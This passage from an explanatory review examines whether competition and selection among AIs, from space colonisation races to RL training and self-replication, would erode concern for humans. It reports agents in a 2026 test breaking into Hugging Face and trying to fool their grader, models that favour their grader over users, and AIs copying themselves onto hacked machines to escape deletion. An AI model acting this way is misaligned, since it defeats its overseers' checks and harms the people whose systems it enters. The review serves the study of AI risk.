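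Hanson, whose work on uploads influenced the chapter, is less troubled by this future. In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject such descendants to parents who disown their children, and asks them to study the descendants' lives closely before deciding. He allows that people might still reject these descendants, and says he couldn't confidently call those people wrong.

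### Alexander's Moloch and two kinds of race

The blogger Scott Alexander responded to the chapter in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), while he was still reading the book. He went further than Bostrom, who he said hedged a lot. He was fairly sure that brutal competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other *necessarily* removes everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. He gave no model of how this would happen, and said he was asserting his claims rather than defending each at length. He also thought it more likely that a single power would end up in charge.

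Later that month, Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, extended the idea to much of human life. He used the name Moloch, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for competitions that reward people for sacrificing some other value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others die out or follow them, until everyone is in about the same position as before but has less of what they valued. His examples include arms races, fishermen who pollute the water they share, and rats that multiply until only those that do nothing but compete can survive. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain these competitions, but he thought technology could weaken the restraints. Uploads, for example, could copy themselves until no spare resources remained.

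Carlsmith argued in 2025 that the essay doesn't adequately separate two problems. One is a race that leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. Suppose a hundred fishermen share a lake, a filter costs $30 a month, and each fisherman without one costs everyone on the lake $1 a month in lost fish. A fisherman who removes his filter saves $30 and loses $1. If all hundred remove theirs, each saves $30 but loses $100. They would all gain from an enforceable agreement to use filters.

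The other problem is that some competitors may have an advantage because of what they value, and so have no wish to stop. Carlsmith describes this as a failure of the *strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano's idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals and so have no built-in disadvantage. In Carlsmith's examples, an agent that refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying, and an agent that has to protect frail biological humans is vulnerable in a way its rivals aren't. Such agents can lose even if nobody wastes anything, and the winners, like the locusts described earlier, may be content with the result. An agreement can't help if one side prefers things as they are, so the remaining option is to restrain that side. Carlsmith is frightened by how much control this might take.

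The rats could be an example of either problem. If they would all rather have fewer young and more leisure, a limit on births would benefit every one of them. If the winners care only about multiplying, they would refuse it. Carlsmith uses Hanson's race to the stars as his example of a wasteful race, on the grounds that all the racers would prefer to go slower. But Hanson assumed that colonists at the leading edge value only further landings, and such colonists might not want to slow down. A race could start among competitors who would welcome a truce and continue until selection had replaced them with competitors who wanted to race.

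If AIs all cared a little about humans, and threatened them only because each AI feared falling behind the others, they would be in the fishermen's position. They would all gain from a treaty that protected Earth. An AI that didn't care about humans would gain nothing from the protection itself, so the others would have to offer it something else or force it to comply.

Alexander had some justification for treating the two problems together, because his preferred remedy, a single power that looks after human values, would deal with both. Milder remedies may not deal with both. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, calls him too pessimistic and suggests that things look much better if people are 95% selfish rather than completely so. A little unselfishness might well be enough to keep the filters running. But where unselfishness slows an agent's growth, selection would gradually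 remove the agents that have it.

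## The reply that patient agents can expand as fast as any, 2012 to 2025

In the earlier arithmetic, an agent falls behind because it spends resources on things other than growth while it is still competing. A *patient agent* avoids this by putting all its resources into growth now and pursuing its other values later. The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument against Hanson's conclusion in a 2012 blog post.

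Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. If the Locusts were bound to take almost everything, little could be done to prevent the waste. But if the two sides split the universe without burning up its resources, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could also travel at nearly top speed and wait to create happy lives until they had reached the furthest galaxies.

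### What the instructions weigh

Both civilisations would use *Von Neumann probes*, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find on arrival. The Eudaimonians' probes have to carry one extra instruction, to switch to making happy lives at the end.

A probe of this kind already needs an AI, star maps and a huge technical library. Shulman thought the extra instructions might add a billionth to that data. The data is only a small part of the craft, which also carries engines, fuel, shielding and factory equipment, so he guessed that the instructions might slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Uneven gaps between stars or a single bad meteorite strike would matter far more.

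The trillionth is a guess, but it leaves plenty of room for error. Even if Shulman was too optimistic by a factor of a million, the Eudaimonians would be 10,000 light-years behind after the same voyage, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

The instructions don't have to describe a good future in detail either. They could require the probe to obey further orders that travel behind the frontier, so a civilisation could launch probes before working out what it wanted.

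Shulman agreed that any speed penalty would be too much if unclaimed resources went on forever. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart and one is slower by a trillionth. By the time the faster one had travelled a trillion trillion light-years, the slower one would be a trillion light-years behind. The faster one would have surrounded it long before then and taken nearly everything else, though the slower one might keep a region billions of light-years across. In our universe the race can't last that long, because space is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable.

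He also thought mutation would be a much smaller problem for probes than for animals, because a computer can compare several copies of its data and correct errors. Mutants that did lose the instructions would gain only about a trillionth in speed, so they would not have time to displace the rest.

### Burning resources along the way

Hanson's colonists also burn resources to go faster, and Shulman's answer to that is less reassuring. In his extreme examples, colonists behind the front might take apart solar systems to build many-stage rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up. They might also dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, then send advice that would make the frontier a trillionth faster for a while.

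Locusts would do such things wherever they gave any advantage. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do them too at first, as long as they expected to end up with more resources for worthwhile lives. With a billion star systems still to claim, burning one is worthwhile if it raises the final total by more than a billionth, but with only a hundred left, it has to raise the total by more than 1%. The Eudaimonians would therefore cut back as the universe filled up, and would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached. They could keep their share of the territory by being patient, but some of it may already have been burned by the time they want to use it.

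Hanson accepted most of this in the post's comments. He agreed that a group with a large part of the initial frontier could control a large part of whatever was left unburned. The group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for its own purposes only once that oasis had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He added that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

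His answer assumes that someone can give a machine a goal that lasts for billions of years. A misaligned AI that can copy itself exactly may find this easier than its makers did, since it only has to preserve goals it already has.

Another commenter doubted that anyone would build probes to create happy lives in distant galaxies, since the builders would gain nothing personally and probes that only reproduce would be simpler to make. Shulman replied that the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and that people would be unlikely to support a plan to create such "locusts". Probes with a further purpose could offer their backers a defensive buffer, scientific information and, from nearby stars, some resources. This is a reasonable point about who would launch first, but it doesn't rule out a small group launching locusts anyway.

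### Long jumps and few generations

Hanson's race selects so strongly because it has so many generations. In the worked example above, colonists hop 47 light-years at a time, which comes to more than 200 million generations over 10 billion light-years. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) examines whether a mature civilisation would need to expand in hops like these.

In Sandberg's model, a civilisation has a certain mass of resources and can turn matter into energy perfectly. It makes a fraction f of the mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them. If c is the speed of light, each probe leaves at a speed of

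v = c√(1 − f²)

If 27% of the mass becomes probes, they travel at about 96% of the speed of light. At that speed, the mass of one solar system is enough to send more than 5 million kilograms of probes towards each of the roughly 10^22 stars that Sandberg counts in the reachable universe. An earlier design of his needs only a small part of a solar system. It sends a probe to every reachable galaxy, and each probe then builds more probes for the stars around it, so reaching every star takes about two generations of probes.

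Selection has little effect over so few generations. A lineage that set aside 1% of its stock at each launch would still have 98% of its rivals' numbers after two generations. In Hanson's race, setting aside the same 1% left it with less than a billionth of their numbers after 2,100 generations.

Stopping more often does extend a probe's reach, because a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies around it as space expands, and stopping lets it refuel and accelerate again. A single launch at half the speed of light reaches about 4 billion light-years. Stopping every billion years raises that to about 7.5 billion, and stopping continually would raise it only to 7.7 billion. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from a few dozen stops at most, and after 30 stops the lineage that sets aside 1% would still have 74% of its rivals' numbers.

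The two models differ mainly in how dangerous they assume the journey is. The number of probes needed to get one through rises exponentially with distance, so long jumps become hopeless beyond a fairly sharp limit. The worked example for Hanson's model assumed that 10% of seeds fail per light-year, which forces colonists to make short hops. Sandberg's estimates are far lower. Even inside a galaxy, he puts the chance of hitting an object more than a kilometre across at roughly one in 100 trillion per light-year. He is less sure about gravel and dust, but thinks that shielding could probably handle them at moderate speeds. If he is wrong about that, colonists would again have to make short hops, and selection would again be strong.

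If probes could gather matter and copy themselves without stopping, as one later proposal suggests, a single voyage might contain a great many generations. But the probes would have to accelerate everything they collected to their own speed, which would take so much energy that it might slow them down.

The race can be unfair even if it lasts only a few generations. When two groups start together with the same technology, and each can see what the other is doing, Sandberg finds that the group with more resources gets everything. It sends a probe of the same mass to each of its rival's targets and uses its extra resources to make its probes faster. The smaller group could concentrate on a few targets, but the larger one could do the same. The smaller group's best hopes are secrecy, luck, or a physical speed limit that both sides have already reached.

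A poorer group can also overtake a richer one by planning. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sets off at 83% of the speed of light and reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group, limited to 55% of the speed of light, would take 361 years. But if the poorer group first settles nearby stars and pools their resources, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources.

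These contests favor whichever group has the most resources or the best plan, whatever its values. A small handicap can also hurt a group more than it would under selection. If both sides could see everything and luck played no part, a group that gave up 1% of its resources before the launch might lose every target to an otherwise equal rival.

### Copying any strategy

Christiano (2019) made a much more general version of the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Shulman's patient agents copy one strategy, fast expansion, in one kind of contest. Christiano considers any strategy, including in business and politics, that an AI with bad goals might use to gain influence over the long-run future. He assumes that a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of *flexible influence*, which they can decide how to use later.

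The name comes from mathematics, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that one player can do at least as well as another by copying them. Jessica Taylor had applied the idea to coalitions in 2017, and Christiano built on her argument. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should have 99% of the total.

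The assumption is quite plausible for ordinary ways of gathering resources. An AI that works for humans can run the same business as a paperclip maximiser and give the humans the money. Christiano didn't think the assumption was strictly true, and he listed eleven ways it could fail, but he called it a good enough approximation to start from.

One of the failures occurs when humans spend more of their resources in the short term than an AI does. If an AI that starts with 1% of the influence puts all its resources into the long-run future, and humans put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with nearly 10%. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage, and thought a majority might recover its loss by taxing savers. Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a one-time loss could waste much of the universe's potential value, if people would on reflection have wanted to save more. Christiano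 replied that he was also worried about people who didn't understand or care about the long-term future.

Human bodies are another weak point. An AI that only wants paperclips can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people rely on, and an AI that is trying to protect people can't make an equivalent threat. Machines depend on complex infrastructure too, so the paperclip AI may have some of the same weakness. Christiano thought that putting people in cold storage and reviving them later would work as a last resort, though most people would be very unhappy if that were necessary. He thought it almost certainly wouldn't be.

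Wei Dai found a failure that patience doesn't fix, and illustrated it with a small game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Player A would most like to win, but would be fairly satisfied if B won. B only cares about winning. The payoffs are:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

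A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button. Whoever presses the button has a 60% chance of winning; otherwise both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choice, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

B would press, because 60% of 3 is 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A can predict this, so passing is worth only 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A can't copy B's strategy because A cares about what would be lost if both sides failed. Taylor's argument avoids this by assuming that one side's gain is always the other's loss, which isn't true when both can be ruined. An AI that cared about humans might be in A's position when facing one that didn't.

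### Carlsmith's locusts

In July 2025, Carlsmith gave other reasons to doubt that patient agents can expand as fast as any. His main example is the locust, which can burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, while a patient agent may have to hold back. He also worried about arms races. If attackers have the advantage, the patient agent must keep building weapons, and it can't negotiate a reduction because locusts like building weapons.

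He conceded that the example was "a little cheat-sy", because he could search through all possible values and pick the one that caused the most trouble. Real competition might never produce a rival with that value. Some of his other examples involve less unusual rivals. An agent that doesn't mind if its descendants want different things can save the resources others use to keep their values from drifting. An agent that doesn't stop to reflect may also move sooner, even if it is making a mistake by its own standards.

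Sandberg's formulas allow a rough estimate of how much speed burning a galaxy would gain. Suppose a very fast probe and its fuel, including the fuel for braking, start with M times the mass of the payload. Over L light-years, the payload arrives about L/M years after light would, ignoring the expansion of space. Over 10 billion light-years, a probe with M = 1,000 arrives about 10 million years after light, and doubling the starting mass saves 5 million years. At M = 1 billion, it arrives only 10 years after light, and doubling the starting mass saves 5 years.

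Heat might stop the race for speed well before that. According to *Space races*, gas at interstellar density would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light, and a long, thin probe at about 99.995%. Launching takes about 300 times the payload's mass at the first speed and just under 20,000 times at the second, far less than the mass of a galaxy. A probe at either speed can't go 1% faster, because that would exceed the speed of light. Sandberg concluded that speed would use a very small part of the resources a civilisation could reach.

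Locusts might burn galaxies to send more probes rather than faster ones. In an online debate, someone who took this danger seriously proposed a simple model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it has, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to how much each burned. If both want to finish with as much as possible, each burns half of its holdings and ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy, whereas a truce would have left each with a whole one.

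If one player is instead a locust that burns its entire half-galaxy, the other player's best response is to burn about two-fifths of its own half, which wins it only 29% of the second galaxy. But this assumes the second galaxy is the last one. If holding it is worth at least twice its contents, because it is a base for taking still more, the best response is to burn everything, and the two sides split the galaxy evenly. In this model, a patient agent keeps up with the locust until near the end of the race, as Shulman argued. However, both sides burn everything they have at each stage, a far worse outcome than two patient agents could agree on.

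A locust would reject any agreement to stop burning, but it might still accept a border, because attacking would slow its growth if an attack used up more resources than it could capture. A commenter on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* relied on this reasoning, and thought that a defence advantage in space was about 80% likely, so leaving locusts entirely unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's value. Hanson gave much the same reason for thinking that the first settlers of an oasis could hold it.

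The 20% estimate assumes that locusts take everything if attackers have the advantage and almost nothing if defenders do. The second assumption is reasonable only if locusts start small. If they held half of the initial frontier, they would burn what they reached first even if nobody could be conquered. The expected loss would then be about 60% (a 20% chance of losing everything, plus an 80% chance of losing half).

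The 80% is an intuition, and the same discussion includes reasons to doubt it. The most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets because they can't dodge, so a defender might have to use less efficient ones. Someone might also be able to set off *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. The commenter put the chance that agents could ever do this at about 40%, but didn't count it against the defence advantage because it wouldn't win anyone any resources. Carlsmith was surprised by how often people told him they were confident that defenders would win wars in space.

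### Which values can wait

Shulman's reply works only if an agent can set its values aside completely during the race and pursue them just as well afterwards. A desire for paperclips meets this condition, because a paperclip maximiser loses nothing by making them all at the end. So does a desire for as many happy lives as possible, whenever they happen.

Some agents would get more of what they value by waiting to use their resources. A colder universe allows more computation for the same energy, and Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce the computation they yield by a factor of 10^30. An agent that waits for the universe to cool must guard its stores the whole time, so it depends heavily on defence being easier than attack. Shulman pointed out that an agent under threat could still save some of the value by using its resources quickly.

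The reply fails for agents with impatient values. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year cares about a benefit in a thousand years only about 1/23,000 as much as the same benefit today, and so wouldn't give up much now for the promise of distant galaxies. The composers in the earlier example could save their music for later only if they didn't mind going without it for a very long time.

An agent can't postpone its scruples about methods either. If it refuses to lie, it has to refuse during the race, when lying might help. Christiano accepted that strong preferences about how to acquire resources probably break his assumption, unless the majority agrees to stop anyone unscrupulous. An agent that wants to prevent suffering has a similar problem if the race itself causes suffering. One of Shulman's commenters wondered whether the probes might be conscious and experience each failure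 as something like starvation. Shulman thought this would be a small part of the total, because probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation.

The reply also fits goals better than other values. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk distinguished goals, such as making paperclips, from values that are really ways of surviving, such as an animal's instincts or a traditional culture's customs. An agent can postpone a goal without changing it, but a culture that gives up its customs for a million years in order to compete has probably lost them.

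Finally, an agent can't postpone acting on a value if the race would destroy the thing it values. An AI that wants people to exist at some point could store the information it needs and create them after the race, but an AI that cares about the people alive today has to protect them during it, because they need air, food and a tolerable temperature the whole time.

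## Whether AI systems would evolve by natural selection, 2023 to 2026

The models of Hanson, Bostrom and Shulman begin with agents that have different values and pass them on. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems are becoming such a population. He wrote mostly about AI companies and their products over the next few decades, so his argument starts while humans still choose which AIs to build.

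### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection described earlier (variation, inheritance and unequal growth), which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin.

He expects AIs to vary because people want them for different purposes. If one system leaped to overwhelming power, there would be no population to select from, but he thinks it more likely that many AIs will improve gradually. Their owners will also set different limits. One company might tell its AI not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one might tell its AI not to get caught breaking it.

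Inheritance requires only that new AIs resemble earlier ones. Developers often build a model by modifying an older one. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before.

Unequal growth will favor useful AIs, but also AIs that only seem useful or are hard to get rid of. A company is more likely to keep a system it depends on for its daily operations than one it can easily switch off.

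These conditions only show that some types will spread. Hendrycks needs a further step to conclude that the successful types will be *selfish*, which he defines as spreading their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. His biological example is male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by rivals so that the mother will mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among them. Among AIs, he expects weak limits to win over strict ones, because an AI that will break the law when nobody can catch it has more ways to profit than a law-abiding one. Companies that insist on strict limits or slow human oversight would then lose business to companies that don't. He also doubts that the mechanisms that make animals cooperate would lead AIs to cooperate with humans.

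His definition of selfishness is so broad that it often covers an AI that simply takes over someone's job. "Selection favours selfish AIs" could therefore be true in a world where AIs replace workers and never hurt anyone. His historical evidence has a similar gap. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect, while the deep learning systems that came later are more capable but much harder to understand. Competition did favour the less transparent type of AI, but developers chose it because it worked better, so the example is weak evidence that AIs will come to put their own spread ahead of human lives.

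### How Darwinian is AI development?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that dog breeding meets them too, so we can't predict from them what kind of AI to expect. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as Darwinian to different degrees along several dimensions.

| Dimension | Strongly Darwinian process | AI development |
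|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Files copy almost perfectly |
| Source of variation | Plentiful random mutation and mixing | Mostly deliberate changes by developers |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth, so small changes have small effects | Developers can jump to a very different design |
| Reproductive specialisation | Only special cells, such as eggs and sperm, pass traits on | Model files pass traits on, but so can an AI's output and saved memory |
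| Reasons for success | The organism's own traits | Also the developer's money, chips and marketing |
| Route of inheritance | From parents to offspring | Developers also borrow from rivals |
| Direction | None | Engineers choose what to change and what to keep |

(Boudry and Friederich don't apply reproductive specialisation or reasons for success to AI themselves, so those two entries extend their approach.)

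AIs could borrow useful abilities from their rivals. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to the way bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, and suggests that an AI could work out what code it needs and go and find it. Useful abilities would then spread faster, and separately from the values of the AIs that first had them. If an AI that looks after humans designs a better factory, an indifferent rival can copy it without adopting the concern for humans, and the same is true of copying in the other direction. Values then affect which AI wins only where they themselves slow it down or speed it up.

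Boudry and Friederich consider direction the most important dimension. Engineers direct evolution when they decide what to change and what to keep, and the second decision has more effect. Even if every change were random, the outcome would still depend on what the engineers wanted to keep.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders selected for those traits, killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little importance in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they argue that it greatly affects which traits result. Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous.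 People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill.

### What breeders can't see

Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain how AIs would become selfish. An AI that understands how humans select it could hide its real aims, but it would have to be somewhat selfish already to want to deceive its breeders. They add that for the process to be Darwinian, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

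The first part of this reply seems weaker than the second. Developers judge an AI by its behaviour, but an AI may behave well in tests without any deception and still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that tests of behaviour can't rule out rare catastrophic failures in complex systems. To be 95% confident that an AI fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure, and those tests have to resemble actual use.

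Boudry and Friederich say the danger would become real if superintelligent AIs went *feral*, meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed with each other for resources such as money and computing time. They would also need some source of variation. The comparison with domesticated species is only mildly reassuring about how likely this is. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that returned to the wild, domestication can make an organism worse at surviving on its own, yet many domesticated organisms have done so.

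### Three processes called selection

People use "selection" for at least three processes in this debate. Developers and customers choose which AIs to keep. Training makes some kinds of behaviour more common within a single model. AIs that copied themselves, without humans choosing which ones to copy, would spread at different rates.

The argument about competitive expansion depends on AIs copying themselves, because after a takeover humans would no longer be choosing or training them. Training and the choices of developers and customers still matter because they influence what AIs value when the expansion begins, including whether any care about humans.

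When developers do the selecting, they often copy a training recipe rather than a finished model. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models this as a population of recipes, in which those that do well in evaluation become more common. One heritable trait is how strongly a recipe changes a model after its initial training. Stronger changes can backfire if they improve the model's score on a proxy but make it worse at its actual task.

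Selection by people can also preserve good conduct that seems unprofitable. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model in which every copy of an agent chooses between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. All copies in a generation face the same situation, and those that choose wrongly leave no successors. If an agent's copies always pursue the task, its whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule, so its chance of lasting 20 generations is about 1%.

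The line that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% obey the rule. If each successful copy leaves two successors, this line grows by about 21% per generation, while a line that splits evenly stays the same size. Something similar could happen if customers abandoned every copy of a model after a scandal.

The result depends on humans sometimes rewarding good conduct. An environment that rewards only finished tasks favours agents that care about nothing else, and later training in such an environment can undo good habits learned earlier. Brennan and colleagues find that giving conduct a fixed weight doesn't protect it, because a sufficiently valuable task outweighs it. Their model therefore supports Boudry and Friederich for as long as humans remain in charge, but gives little reassurance about what happens afterwards.

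Even now, humans don't always get what they select for. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026 that gave roughly 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents found a shared software registry and turned it into a message board, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation found that much of their activity was aimed at understanding or fooling the system that graded them. It also found cases of restraint and unrewarded help. The episode shows that AIs under human control can act against their developers' wishes in large numbers, though it doesn't show how the agents came to behave that way.

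### Selection within training

In *reinforcement learning*, developers have a model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make whatever led to high scores more likely. The model's attempts vary, and successful behaviour persists through changes to the model, without any AI copying itself.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why a trait becomes more or less common during this process. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures on a trait, so that researchers can measure and test claims they had mostly argued about in words. The team, which also includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several training set-ups and models.

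The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what will get a high score and does that, whether or not the developers wanted it.

To see why variety could have this effect, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, spread equally over its training environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced in at most 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, it can be reinforced in at most 10. Reward-seeking can be reinforced in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so its relative advantage is much larger when training is varied. An honest strategy that works everywhere, such as trying to do what the user wants, has the same advantage if it scores as well.

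*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model and also accounts for how common reward-seeking is at the start. With enough variety in training, reward-seeking dominates by the end even if it is very rare initially. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, so multiplying the variety by some fixed factor roughly offsets making reward-seeking ten times rarer.

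The experimental evidence so far is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. In December, vigji tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). With only two models to compare, it is hard to know whether the results differ because of the amount of training, the kind of training or something else.

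Several motives can produce the same high scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training can favour equally. It says none of them is certain to arise, partly because developers can change which motives training favours. With *inoculation prompting*, for example, developers tell a model during training that it may exploit flaws in its tasks. A model that exploits them is then following instructions, so training may not teach it to disobey.

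A reward-seeking AI is also quite different from a locust. It seeks high scores, which may not require growing as fast as possible or copying itself. It may have no concern for humans, which would be bad if it took control, but its indifference would come from its training, before any competition among AIs had removed those that cared about humans.

### AIs that copy themselves

Research on AIs that could reproduce without human choice grew quickly in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define the term as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This resembles Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

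Evolvable AI could adapt faster than animals do, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, because such systems could pass on what they learned and improve themselves by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. The release calls for complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

In *Why AI is not about to go feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but thinks the authors overstate how close it is. He also agrees with them that debates about AI risk focus too much on human-level intelligence, which is a somewhat arbitrary threshold. An evolving program could be harmful well below that level, as viruses are.

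*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, defines self-replication strictly: an AI must deploy a complete working copy of itself, including its model weights, its code and the software it runs on, to other machines without human supervision. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, and another in which language models hacked other machines and copied themselves onto them without authorisation. They grant that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

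An AI that can copy itself will start a lasting population only if, as with Hanson's colonies, each copy leaves on average at least one successor that survives to copy itself again. Suppose each escaped AI makes three copies. If defenders delete 70% of them before they can copy themselves, each AI leaves 0.9 successors on average, and after 20 generations the population is about an eighth of its original size. If defenders delete only 60%, each AI leaves 1.2, and the population grows about 38-fold over the same period. A small change in the share deleted can therefore determine whether a population survives for selection to act on.

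Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI systems for five properties that together would allow evolution:

- The system can create new copies or instances without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist in later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging models.
- Some variants do better than others, for example in a market or at avoiding shutdown.
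- The system can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud computers, robots or similar means.

They want regulators to ask whether each system can become a lineage. Developers would also have to record how versions descend from one another, and AIs could not acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. The first property matters most, because a system with only the other four still depends on humans to decide whether it reproduces.

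Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is a reasonable argument for monitoring AI reproduction closely, but it isn't evidence that feral AIs are likely, or that they would have enough time to evolve before somebody stopped them.

### Exact copies and designed successors

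Suppose AIs do end up reproducing by themselves. They might copy their goals so accurately that selection has nothing to work with. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change that Hendrycks also relies on, shows when this would happen:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

- z is 1 if an AI cares about humans and 0 if it doesn't, so the average z̄ is the share of AIs that care.
- w is the number of copies an AI leaves, and w̄ is the average number.
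- Δz is the average difference in z between an AI and its copies.

The first term, selection, is negative if AIs that care about humans leave fewer copies than the rest. The second term covers accidental or deliberate changes between an AI and its copies. If half of all AIs care about humans and they leave 99 copies for every 100 that the others leave, selection lowers the share that cares from 50% to about 49.75% in one generation. But if all AIs have the same goals and copy them exactly, both terms are zero, and even fierce competition leaves those goals unchanged. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without any source of variation.

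Shulman suggested comparing copies to correct errors. A program can also attach a *checksum*, a short code calculated from the whole file, to detect damage. With a 256-bit checksum, only about one randomly damaged copy in 10^77 would go undetected.

If several companies build AIs with different goals, exact copying preserves those differences, and selection can still favour the fastest-growing type. But exact copying can't produce a type more ruthless than any of the founding AIs, so if all of them care about humans at least a little, copying alone won't create AIs that don't care at all.

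Learning is another source of variation, because two identical copies can have different experiences. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents that change themselves as they work, by updating their models, storing memories, creating tools or changing their workflows. It found new safety problems from all four kinds of change, even in agents built on the best models of the time. Such an AI could return to an earlier saved state, as Assadi suggested, but it would first have to distinguish harmless learning from changes in its values.

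An AI that designs a successor can't rely on exact copying, because a better successor has to be different. Boudry and Friederich expect a self-improving AI to choose its changes with foresight, so they see no reason to think the process would be blinder than selective breeding by humans. That seems right if the AI can check what its successor values. If it can't, and many AIs are designing successors separately, they will make different mistakes, and selection will again have variation to act on.

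Those mistakes could do much more damage than selection. Suppose each redesign has a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing an AI's concern for humans without anyone noticing. After 1,000 redesigns, only about 37% of lineages would still care, even if caring had no effect on growth. Over 1,000 doublings, continually using a billionth of their resources to spare humans would shrink the caring AIs by less than a millionth relative to their rivals. Mistakes might also create concern for humans, but such a specific concern is probably easier to lose by accident than to gain. An AI that wants its successors to keep sparing humans therefore has more reason to worry about careless redesign than about being outgrown, unless sparing them takes far more than a billionth of its resources.

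## Whether competition would favour kindness to humans

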